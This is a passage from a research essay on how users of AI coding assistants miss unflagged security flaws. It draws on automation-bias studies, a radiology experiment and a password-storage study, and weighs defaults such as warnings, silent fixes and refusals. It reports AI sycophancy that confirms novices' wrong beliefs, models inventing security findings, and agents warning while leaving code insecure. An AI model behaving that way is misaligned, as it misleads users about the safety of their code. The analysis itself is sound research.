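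The survey by Fawzy and colleagues suggests that people without a programming background may be doing most of the vibe coding. They more often left the writing entirely to the AI, while professionals gave it more context and went back and forth with it. If the higher rate in *SWE-chat* does come from a lack of human attention, non-programmers are most likely to be exposed to it. This is only a plausible guess, because *SWE-chat* doesn't compare users by experience and Fawzy and colleagues didn't examine any code.

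## Why users miss what the assistant does not flag

Users can still find a flaw that the assistant doesn't mention if they look for it. Bappy and colleagues observed 14 engineers who knew a fair amount about security and had the code in front of them, yet 12 caught nothing that the task hadn't pointed out. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain this. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s described another cause, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

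Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when the club organiser publishes the sign-up page because the assistant raised no concerns. A commission error is following the aid's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong, as when the organiser keeps stripping out apostrophes, as the assistant suggested, after Ms O'Reilly has written to complain about her name.

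### Six events that the aid did not announce

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experiment was the first to directly compare how people do cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the method in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

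Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right.

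The flights included 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave directions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did better whenever the aid was right. An aid can therefore improve the average result while causing mistakes that people would not have made alone.

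The students without the aid also showed that the gauges were easy to read, so those with the aid must have missed events they were able to notice. The organiser's case is different because someone who can't recognise SQL injection would miss it in the sign-up function whether an assistant or a friend had written it. Automation bias explains why people skip checks they could make, so it fits the engineers better than the organiser.

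The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Though they thought it missed nearly one event in five, they still often failed to look. Those who remembered it making more mistakes tended to make fewer themselves, while those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew they had made.

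Skitka's explanation, as reported by Aviation Today, is partly that people avoid mental effort when they can. Skitka also cites research showing that people work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task with a group, and thinks they treat a computer as a member of the group. Finally, people defer to authority, and many assume that the computer is smarter than they are.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks need their attention at the same time. They found this complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A programmer trying to get a feature working is in much the same position as the students with the joystick, since the feature takes up the attention that a security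 check would need.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this kind of over-reliance "misuse", but they don't blame only the operator. They use "abuse" for automating a function without considering how people will perform afterwards, which leaves the operator with whatever duties the machine doesn't cover. Vibe coding comes close to this, since it leaves the user, at least in principle, to notice every problem that produces no error message.

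### Telling people to check

If people miss things because they stop looking, the obvious remedy is to tell them to look. Skitka's NASA report describes a test of this with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, told a second that they had to, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

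Students who had lessons about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and the lessons, the order to verify, the word on the screen and a second person watching the same gauges made no significant difference to them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their journal article on the experiment.

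A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check at a particular moment. When the aid doesn't announce an event, there is no message for the word "Verify" to appear beside, so the student has to watch the gauges the whole time to catch it.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness. The students in both experiments received such a warning about their aid. A user who takes it seriously may question strange advice but still never wonder about a flaw the assistant didn't mention.

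Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which are the ones that matter when an assistant says nothing. Teaching people to ask "is this secure?" might work better than teaching them to be vigilant, because it is a single action they can take at a fixed point, such as before publishing, and it makes the assistant give an answer they can check. The training in Skitka's experiment included nothing like this.

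### Does experience help?

Premise 4 implies that experienced people should be better at catching the aid's errors. Radiologists are a good test of this because they train for years to read images that an AI system can also read. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

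| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, moderate experience made little difference. Very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the images wrong.

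*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, accepts that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was designed well enough to support conclusions about the radiologists it tested, but warns against applying the percentages to ordinary practice. The experiment used no real AI system, and the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the same radiologists would have done without one.

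The experiment is also about commission errors. The researchers found that inexperienced radiologists were more easily swayed than the other groups when the suggested rating was too high, which amounts to a false alarm. An assistant that doesn't mention a flaw makes the opposite mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If so, even experts may find reassurance harder to resist than alarm.

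Other medical research is mixed on whether experience reduces over-reliance on technology. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work in patient safety, summarises a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt of computer systems that advise clinicians. People relied on the technology less as they gained experience and became more confident in their own decisions. But familiarity with the technology could also dull their caution, until they doubted their instincts and accepted inaccurate information.

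The mammography results fit the point about confidence, since AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were less sure of their own ratings. Years of reading mammograms make someone more independent of the aid, but years of using a dependable aid can make them rely on it more. A programmer who has worked with assistants every day since 2023 has a lot of experience using an aid.

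Automation bias seems to extend to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians using a recent language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. The review treats this result as a warning for psychologists, who also have to weigh an AI's advice against what they know about a patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the content warrants, although the studies it found didn't test this directly.

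Bappy and colleagues found that professional engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as boilerplate, the standard code that hardly varies between projects. The assistant did not indicate that one was riskier than the other. Bappy and colleagues also mention a study of ChainBuddy, a tool for setting up sequences of prompts, in which users became dependent on the tool and often missed its mistakes.

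Premise 4 still holds, but in a narrower form. Novices are worse at catching flaws mainly because they can't recognise them. Experts can, but they often don't look, and the mammography results suggest that even long experience only partly protects those who do look from missing flaws. A warning helps both groups, because the organiser learns that there is a flaw and the engineer learns where to look.

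### When silence counts as evidence

The students in the simulator could miss an event simply by not looking, without concluding anything from the aid's silence. A user can also miss a flaw by reasoning from the assistant's silence. The organiser might think, "If there were something wrong with this function, the assistant would have told me." That inference is sound only if the assistant usually reports such flaws, and only people who believe it does are likely to make it.

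A calculation shows how much depends on that belief. When Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2025 on tasks designed to invite flaws, 53% of its answers were vulnerable, and it warned about 22% of those. Suppose that it never warned about safe code. Of 100 answers, 53 are vulnerable and about 12 of those carry a warning. That leaves 88 answers without a warning, of which 41 are vulnerable. So the chance that an answer without a warning is vulnerable is

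41 ÷ 88 ≈ 47%

which is only slightly lower than the 53% chance before the user knew whether there was a warning. The same calculation for other warning rates gives these results:

| Share of vulnerable answers that carry a warning | Chance that an answer without a warning is vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53% |
| 22% | 47% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% |

If the assistant flags nothing, an organiser who believes that it reports nine flaws in ten will put the risk at 10%, when it is really 47%. Someone who knows that the assistant never comments on security won't make this mistake, because they won't take its silence as evidence of safety.

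The models that Sajadi and colleagues tested also warned about exposed passwords and keys far more often than about path traversal, in which a file name leads out of a folder. The lack of a warning was therefore weak evidence that a program contained no exposed password, and almost no evidence that it was free of path traversal. To judge what a missing warning meant, a user would have to know about both flaws and how often the assistant flags each one, and a user who knew that much would hardly need the warning.

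### Warnings that make silence more convincing

An assistant that sometimes warns may teach its users to expect warnings. Suppose it tells the organiser, unasked, not to put the database password in the code. This good advice gives the organiser reason to think the assistant is checking for security problems. If it then writes a page that lets any stranger delete members, and doesn't mention this, the organiser has more reason to feel safe than if it had never brought up security. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately used a similar effect in their study, where the ten correct suggestions at the start made the system look credible before it began to make mistakes.

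Whether occasional warnings do more harm than good depends on how much checking they replace. Let *w* be the share of flaws that the assistant reports, and suppose that the user acts on every report. Let *m₀* be the share of flaws that the user would miss when checking without relying on the assistant, and *m₁* the share of unreported flaws that the same user misses when relying on it. The assistant's warnings leave the user with fewer missed flaws if

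(1 − *w*) × *m₁* < *m₀*

In the flight simulator, *m₀* was 3% and *m₁* was 41%. At those rates, an aid has to announce about 93% of events before people who rely on it miss no more than people who watch the gauges themselves. Few programmers find vulnerabilities as reliably as people in the simulator noticed events on the gauges, so a coding assistant can be useful even if it flags a much smaller share of vulnerabilities.

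Consider two users with invented figures, and an assistant that reports 22% of flaws:

| | Misses when checking alone (*m₀*) | Misses among unreported flaws when relying on the assistant (*m₁*) | Total missed with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Organiser | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The engineer would do better to ignore the warnings and keep checking. The organiser has no such checks to give up, so every warning helps. If occasional warnings make anyone worse at finding flaws, it is more likely to be people who could have found some themselves.

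The organiser could still give up other precautions, though. Someone unsure about a page might show it to a friend who programs, use a ready-made form instead, or collect names without email addresses. An assistant that seems to be checking for danger could make these precautions look unnecessary. The formula leaves them out, and they may be the only protection for a person who can't read code.

An assistant that warns too seldom can mislead its users. Reporting more flaws is the straightforward way to make its silence more trustworthy, but users can stop paying attention if it warns too often. Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real problem is. If the problem is rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false, and people learn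 to ignore them.

### Novices and an agreeable chatbot

An assistant can also reassure people by agreeing with them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how this affects novices looking for mistakes in code. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs, one that trains a model to sort people by income and one that does the same for wines by quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. One mistake was failing to adjust for training data that contained ten times as many examples of one group as of the other.

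Every student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. Both ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misunderstandings and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers instructed the more sycophantic chatbot to support the student's beliefs anyway. The other had no such instruction and generally corrected the student. Both chatbots did about equally well on general computer science questions.

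The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's picks that are correct with the share of correct cases it finds. They scaled the results so that the original program scored 0% and a fully corrected one scored 100%. Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one, and the 4.8% was not significantly different from no improvement. The gap between the chatbots is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), although results varied widely between students.

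Students spent about 47% of their work with the more sycophantic chatbot acting on unhelpful confirmation of a wrong idea, compared with 3% with the other. Their questions did not cause this difference, since they brought a similar number of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent. One student received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm a mistaken theory and spent several turns trying to get it to run, explaining, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

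Before and after each task, the students also rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot moved their ratings towards the right answers, especially on statements they had been wrong about. The other chatbot did not significantly change their wrong beliefs. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the less sycophantic one mostly changed how sure they were.

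Afterwards, only seven of the 24 could describe a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed some other difference, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They did sense part of the difference, since they gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and thought their programs had improved more with it, but they didn't trust the other one less.

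Several blamed themselves instead. One student attributed the worse result to having asked uninformed questions. Another said of the more sycophantic chatbot, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." No one had assigned these students the burden of asking, but they took it on and saw the chatbot's failure to correct them as their own failure to prompt it. The second student also believed that the chatbot should correct users who are wrong. Someone who expects that will naturally take the absence of a correction as approval.

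The experiment provides only limited evidence about ordinary assistants. One chatbot was instructed to agree, and the other had help from a model with access to the answers, so the gap between two commercial products would probably be smaller. All the participants were novices, so Bo and colleagues can't say whether experts would have resisted the sycophancy better. The sycophantic chatbot seemed to do less harm to how well students' confidence matched the facts if they used chatbots frequently, but these students were no better at noticing that it was sycophantic.

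In an early trial, the two chatbots behaved alike when people asked an open question, such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because the question contained no belief for them to agree with. The researchers therefore encouraged students to form theories first and ask about those. The trial suggests that people who want honest criticism from an assistant would do better to ask what is wrong before saying what they think.

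Correction doesn't always work, either. One student was sure that a model could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data too closely) because it used only six kinds of information. The less sycophantic chatbot explained that the model was overfitting. The student ignored this advice and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

These novices could also see that their changes weren't helping, because their screen displayed the program's scores. The organiser has no such feedback, because a sign-up page has no score for security and looks just as finished with the flaw as without it.

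### Would people take more care if it mattered?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that nothing was at stake. The students who missed a gauge were using a simulator, and the radiologists' ratings did not affect any patient's treatment. One student in the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues said they would have secured the passwords if the work had been for a real company. People with a real database to protect might check far more carefully.

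Users would probably check more, at least if they expected to answer for the result. But what people say about their own standards doesn't reliably predict what they do. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

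Those pilots' training is meant to make careful checking automatic, but it failed in a simulator much like the cockpits they knew. The simulator results don't show whether they would do the same with passengers on board.

People at work also lack some of the help that experiments provide. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and they had instruments that were always right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Those conditions are more common in an office than in a one-hour experiment.

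The real applications that Deng and colleagues examined had flaws despite whatever was at stake, but we can't tell from this how carefully their creators checked.

Higher stakes make people more careful only if they know about them, and don't teach people what to look for. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with an assistant were more confident that their code was secure than participants without one, and people who feel safe have little reason to look harder. The organiser may care a great deal about the members' email addresses and still not check the page, because a box for typing a name doesn't look like something that could expose those addresses.

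## What unrequested criticism costs, and whether it works

An unrequested warning would at least give the organiser a reason to recheck the name box. But it protects people only if the organiser believes and acts on it, and such warnings have to be right often enough to deserve that trust.

### A warning about MD5

The most direct test of such warnings is *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), in which the researchers asked 76 freelance developers, in four groups, to write code that stores passwords. Three of the groups had an assistant that resembled ChatGPT, but the researchers had rigged it to suggest scrambling the passwords with a hash function called MD5. Computers can calculate MD5 so fast that someone with a stolen database can try billions of guesses a second. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt,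 are deliberately slow to limit this kind of guessing.

The researchers tried three ways of protecting people from this advice: prompts about security, warnings that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on password storage from OWASP and from NIST, the American standards agency. All three made the freelancers more aware of security. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the freelancers who were warned about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak implementation, believing it was secure and often saying they were confident.

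About a third of the people who saw the warning still ended up with weak code, though that fraction is imprecise. Four equal groups would have 19 people each. If only one group saw the warning, 32% would be six people, and a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 54% would fit the result.

Programmers held this mistaken belief long before they had assistants. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), the original experiment with 20 students, one participant was sure "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. It also describes freelancers who confused hashing with Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse. Some programmers still confuse the two now that they have assistants. In the freelancer experiment by Yardim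 and colleagues, eight of the 80 final versions still used Base64, even though everyone who had first submitted plain text had been asked to fix it.

A warning to such a person has to change a belief, and "MD5 is insecure" only contradicts it. A warning that explains how an attacker would recover the passwords and includes a ready-to-use bcrypt version would probably work better, but we can't tell from the 32% figure how much better.

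The MD5 experiment used an artificial set-up. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) reports that the ordinary ChatGPT, when asked five times to store a password securely, used bcrypt four times. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people respond to a warning, but not of how often they would need one.

A provider could make any of the three interventions a default. A reminder to think about security could appear under every answer, since it requires no knowledge of the code. A warning requires a way to detect the flaw. The provider can train the model on the guidelines, or the deployer can put them in the system prompt, so users don't have to see them.

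This makes the warning in the experiment seem like an odd default. A product that can recognise MD5 in its own suggestion can replace it with bcrypt, so nobody has to persuade the user. Warnings are more useful for flaws in code the user brought, and for flaws like missing authorization, which the assistant can't fix until the user makes a decision.

### Advice that arrives at a bad moment

Yardim and colleagues also recorded what students did when the real ChatGPT gave them security advice they hadn't requested. One was the student who used every suggestion except the hashing. The researchers had told another student to store the passwords securely. When this student asked ChatGPT about something else, it recommended hashing and salting the passwords, but the student kept trying to make the program run and never added either. A third student, who had never heard of salting, added a salt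 because ChatGPT strongly recommended it.

Three students are too few to show how often people take such advice, but the circumstances help explain why people might not. Only eight of the 21 students ever got the program to store anything. Someone struggling to connect to a database has little attention left for a paragraph about salting passwords, so the same advice might do more good once the program works.

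A warning could also help when a student replaces bcrypt, as with the student who couldn't install it and got a hash without a salt. Another student also gave up on bcrypt, but had read ChatGPT's explanation of salting and asked for a random salt. The replacement code included one and scored 5 out of 7.

Yardim and colleagues recommend that assistants warn people who ask for an insecure implementation, and link this recommendation to the students who turned down the secure library and got something weaker. Such a warning should rarely be a false alarm, because the assistant has just suggested the stronger method and can compare the two without searching the code for a flaw.

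### How many warnings would be right?

An assistant would have to search for most of the flaws it warns about, and a search can be wrong. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and 200 of the resulting programs contain a serious flaw. If it flags 80% of the flawed programs and 10% of the 800 sound ones, it gives 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so 67% of its warnings are correct.

Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 programs are flawed and that the assistant is exactly as good at telling them apart:

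| | 200 of 1,000 flawed | 50 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Flaws missed | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that a program without a warning is flawed | 5% | 1% |

In general, if *p* is the share of programs with a flaw, *d* the share of flawed programs that the assistant flags, and *f* the share of sound programs that it flags by mistake, the share of warnings that are right is

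*d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

As *p* falls, false alarms from the many sound programs make up a larger share of the warnings. If a provider trains a model to write safer code but leaves the checker unchanged, the checker's warnings therefore become less trustworthy. To keep two-thirds of the warnings correct when only 50 programs are flawed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2%.

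The share of warnings that are correct also depends on the type of flaw. Models in Veracode's October test avoided SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. On those tasks, 97% of this example checker's warnings about cross-site scripting would be correct, but only 61% of its warnings about SQL injection would be. Everyday requests invite these flaws less often, so both figures would be lower in practice. Still, a provider introducing warnings gradually could begin with the flaws its models produce most.

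False alarms take less of an expert's time than one might expect. If each one takes five minutes to dismiss, the 95 false alarms take almost eight hours, or about 12 minutes for every flaw the assistant correctly flags. Many companies would gladly spend that long to find a serious vulnerability. But the false alarms mostly go to people whose programs didn't have the flaws, and they may see no reason to keep checking them.

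The organiser can't dismiss a false alarm, because they don't know what the warning means. They will probably tell the assistant to fix it, and the assistant will then rewrite code that was fine and might break it.

Even a correct warning can be useless. If the biologist's private program has a real SQL injection flaw, a warning about it counts as correct in the table, although nobody else can exploit the flaw. For her, the share of warnings worth reading is lower than 67%, and possibly zero.

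### Why programmers stop reading warnings

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, have given programmers unrequested warnings for decades, and many programmers avoid these tools. Bappy and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues, who found that programmers misread the warnings, lacked the context to judge how serious they were, or had trouble fitting the tools into their work. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *SWR-Bench* that tools built on fixed rules can be rigid and prone to false positives.

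An assistant could overcome some of these problems. It can explain the cause of a flaw, as the models that Sajadi and colleagues tested usually did. It can also answer a follow-up question and consider what the user is trying to build.

But a language model can also make a false alarm more convincing. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a blog post about AI-assisted security reports, complains that a model would "rather hallucinate a finding than admit that it found nothing". Such a report may describe an attack that works only if the program's owner has already done something reckless. A report on the sign-up page might warn that anyone who can edit the database file could approve their own membership. That is true, but someone who can edit the file doesn't need a flaw in the page. The post advises readers to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions.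 An expert can do that and judge the answer, but the organiser sees a fluent warning and can't tell that the condition is absurd.

Zeng and colleagues tested AI code review in realistic conditions, using 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from 12 popular Python projects. They gave each reviewing tool the project's complete code, then checked whether its report covered the problems that the pull request's history had revealed. The tools and models didn't yet perform well enough, though reasoning models did better than others. Having a model compare several reviews of the same change, keep the valid points and discard the mistakes improved the combined score for misses and false alarms (F1) by up to 43.67%. The test covered problems ranging from logic errors to outdated documentation, so the results may differ for vulnerabilities alone.

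Better accuracy won't solve everything, because people also stop noticing accurate messages that they see too often, an effect called habituation. Distrust should fade if the warnings improve, but a habituated user no longer reads them closely enough to notice the improvement. Users would be especially likely to tune out a fixed reminder under every answer, since it never changes and contains no information about the code above it. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly users of coding assistants become habituated, so deciding how often to warn them is partly guesswork.

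A stricter threshold could still protect more people. Suppose one assistant flags 80% of flaws, but also so many trivial matters that users read only half of its warnings. Its users learn of 40% of the flaws. Another assistant flags only 60%, but users read 90% of its warnings and learn of 54% of the flaws. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a provider should count the flaws that people fix as well as those the assistant mentions.

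The best evidence that unrequested warnings work outside a laboratory comes from GitHub, a website where many programmers keep their projects. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analysed security-related changes over the whole history of more than 50,000 projects and found that security alerts, security updates and code scanning all improved security, although by very different amounts. The alerts helped even though one would expect the people who run these projects to be the most tired of them. But these people generally know how to program, so they may respond better to an alert than the organiser would.

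### Five possible defaults

A default that reveals more to the user usually also interrupts an expert more:

| What the assistant does unasked | What the user learns | What it costs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the secure version without comment | Nothing | Little, unless the expert wanted something else |
| Adds a short warning | That there is a flaw, and perhaps why it matters | A few seconds, or minutes if the warning is wrong |
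| Asks a question before writing | That there is a decision to make | An interruption, sometimes over something obvious |
| Has a separate step review the finished code | Whatever the review reports | Waiting, computing costs and findings to sort |
| Refuses to finish until the user deals with a serious flaw | That this flaw is serious, or how to get around the refusal | A blocked program whenever the assistant is wrong |

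Writing the secure version has the most evidence, since most of the experiments with security requests measured the code and not the conversation. Andročec favours building a security paragraph into prompt templates and lists four practices: asking for security explicitly, limiting the request to what the application needs, naming the libraries to use, and auditing what the agent installs. The organiser could do none of these, but a company could do all four for its customers by writing the instruction, keeping a list of approved packages and running the audit automatically. Naming the packages matters because adding the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages in Andročec's experiment.

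OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, published a guide with ready-made instructions that people can give to an assistant. The instructions cover topics such as security headers, safe file handling and well-known cryptography libraries. Some apply only under a condition, such as "if running as a service". This leaves the model to determine what the application needs, which might avoid additions such as a login package in a program that only greets visitors.

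A silent fix can also conflict with what an expert wants. A teacher who needs a page with a working SQL injection flaw for a security class will have to argue with the assistant or undo its fixes. Such cases are rare, and one sentence from the user should be enough to override the default.

The more serious drawback is that users learn nothing and so can't tell when the fix has failed. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that more than half of over 6,000 AI-written patches for six recently disclosed, high-impact vulnerabilities didn't fully fix the flaw. Those vulnerabilities were much harder to repair than the sign-up function, which only needs a placeholder. But when a flaw is difficult to fix, an assistant that silently attempts a repair may leave the flaw in place and give the user no reason to look for it. Bappy and colleagues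 also cite Ortloff and colleagues, who found that people lose their sense of control and awareness as security processes become less visible.

An assistant can fix the code and add a short message, such as "I used a placeholder so that nobody can put database commands in the name box." An expert can skip the message, and the organiser learns that a name box can be dangerous, which may help with the next page. A reader who ignores the message still has safe code, which avoids the main weakness of warnings in the MD5 experiment. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested sometimes added a warning to code they had left insecure. A default that rewarded warnings alone could encourage more of this.

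Clarifying questions suit decisions that only the user can make. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, built an assistant that asks such questions. A small model rates how clear a request is, and if the request is too vague, another model writes a question. The assistant repeats this until it reaches a limit or the request is clear, then writes the code. People preferred its final answers to an ordinary assistant's in 82% of cases for precision and focus, and in 78% for fit with the context.

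That design wouldn't help the organiser much, because the original request isn't vague. It specifies the language, the database and what the function should do. It doesn't specify who may add a member, and the organiser hasn't noticed that this needs deciding. A security default would have to look for missing decisions like this one, not unclear wording. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much unnecessary questions burden users. To compare the questions themselves, Darji and Lutellier used only requests they had confirmed were too vague, and their raters were undergraduate research assistants with two to four years of coding experience.

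Experts may object to more than the delay. Bappy and colleagues describe a test of Codellaborator, an assistant that offers help without being asked, in which users feared losing ownership and understanding of their code. Asking first at least leaves the decision with the user. But if the assistant asks too many questions, users may start to answer "yes" to everything, which makes the questions useless as a safeguard.

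After fixing the upload bug, one engineer asked Gemini CLI whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues found such home-made safeguards effective when people used them, but their use depended on individual initiative. A separate review would provide this check for everyone. It would also be better timed than a warning in the middle of the work, because the program would already be running.

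The review has to be about security, however. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, Copilot corrected many flaws when asked for a security review, but asking it to "review your changes" did little. Combining several reviews, as Zeng and colleagues did, could reduce false alarms, but someone has to pay for each extra review. The expense may be reasonable before an application goes online but wasteful after every edit.

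There is little direct evidence about refusing to finish. The closest evidence is a request for a secure version that Yardim and colleagues sent to freelancers whose code stored passwords in plain text. Most of them then hashed the passwords, so a firm stop can get capable people to use skills they already have. But some freelancers met the request with Base64, which makes passwords look protected without securing them.

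The organiser has less skill and more reason to look for a way around the refusal. The students who couldn't install bcrypt soon gave up and chose a weaker method that worked immediately. Someone whose assistant refuses to finish a sign-up page might claim that the page is only a test, or switch to another assistant.

False alarms also do much more harm when the assistant refuses. If 50 of 1,000 programs were flawed, the assistant in the earlier example would block 95 sound programs to stop 40 flawed ones. Refusing could make sense for a few very harmful flaws that an assistant can identify almost without error, such as storing the public's passwords in plain text. Even then, it would usually be simpler for the assistant to hash the passwords.

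### Adjusting warnings to the user's skill

Many of these drawbacks affect experts, while many of the benefits go to beginners, so it might make sense to give each group a different default. Yardim and colleagues suggest that future research explore this, with beginners getting simple explanations and examples that fit their program, and experienced developers getting more advanced suggestions that don't slow them down. According to Bappy and colleagues, research on people who build simulations with a language model found that novices need much more support than experts, but it didn't treat security knowledge as a separate kind of expertise.

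An assistant could infer skill from the user's vocabulary, code, mistakes or a memory of earlier conversations, or it could just ask. Any of these gives some indication of how well the user can program, but that is often a poor guide to whether they would catch the flaw, which is what matters here.

A beginner who has watched many tutorials might ask for "a RESTful endpoint with async database access". The request sounds professional, particularly if another AI system helped to write it, so the assistant leaves out the explanation of SQL injection, and the beginner misses the only warning they were going to get. An expert might type "add login" because it is quicker, and get three paragraphs on what a password hash is. This mistake does less harm, because the expert loses only a few seconds and may be annoyed.

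In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, detailed technical instructions made known flaws return more often, so agents may already be making the first of these mistakes. If assistants also stopped warning the people who write such instructions, the warnings would disappear where they were most needed.

Real experience can also be a poor guide, as it was among the freelancers whom Jost and colleagues asked to work without AI. Confidence is an even worse guide, since the freelancers who accepted MD5 after a warning were often sure of their choice. Polished English would be misleading too, because an excellent programmer may write clumsy prompts in a second language, and the 159 freelancers in the study by Jost and colleagues lived in 42 countries.

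Even a good test of skill would make many harmful mistakes if true experts are rare. Suppose that an assistant classifies 90% of security experts and 90% of everyone else correctly, and stops warning the people it takes for experts:

| | 200 experts among 1,000 users | 50 experts among 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who stop getting warnings | 180 | 45 |
| Other people who stop getting warnings | 80 | 95 |
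| Share of those without warnings who aren't experts | 31% | 68% |

The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms.

One error does much more harm than the other, so it would be safer to let apparent skill affect the wording of a warning but not whether the user gets one. An expert might see "unescaped output in `name`, stored XSS", while the organiser might see an explanation of how a visitor's text can run as a program in another member's browser. If the assistant misjudges the user's skill, an expert has to skim a longer message, or a beginner has to ask what the short one means, which is still much easier than asking about a flaw nobody has mentioned.

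Adjusting warnings to the program may also be more useful than adjusting them to the person. The biologist needs fewer warnings because nobody else uses her program, not because of any expertise in databases. An agent that can see a whole project can often tell whether strangers will use it and whether it stores other people's data. If it can't, it can ask who will use the program, which a beginner can answer as well as an expert.

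## Where products, policies and laws place the task

Some coding products now review code without being asked. Others offer a review that someone has to install, switch on or start with a typed command, and the club organiser won't do any of these unless they already suspect a problem.

### The same agent in two places

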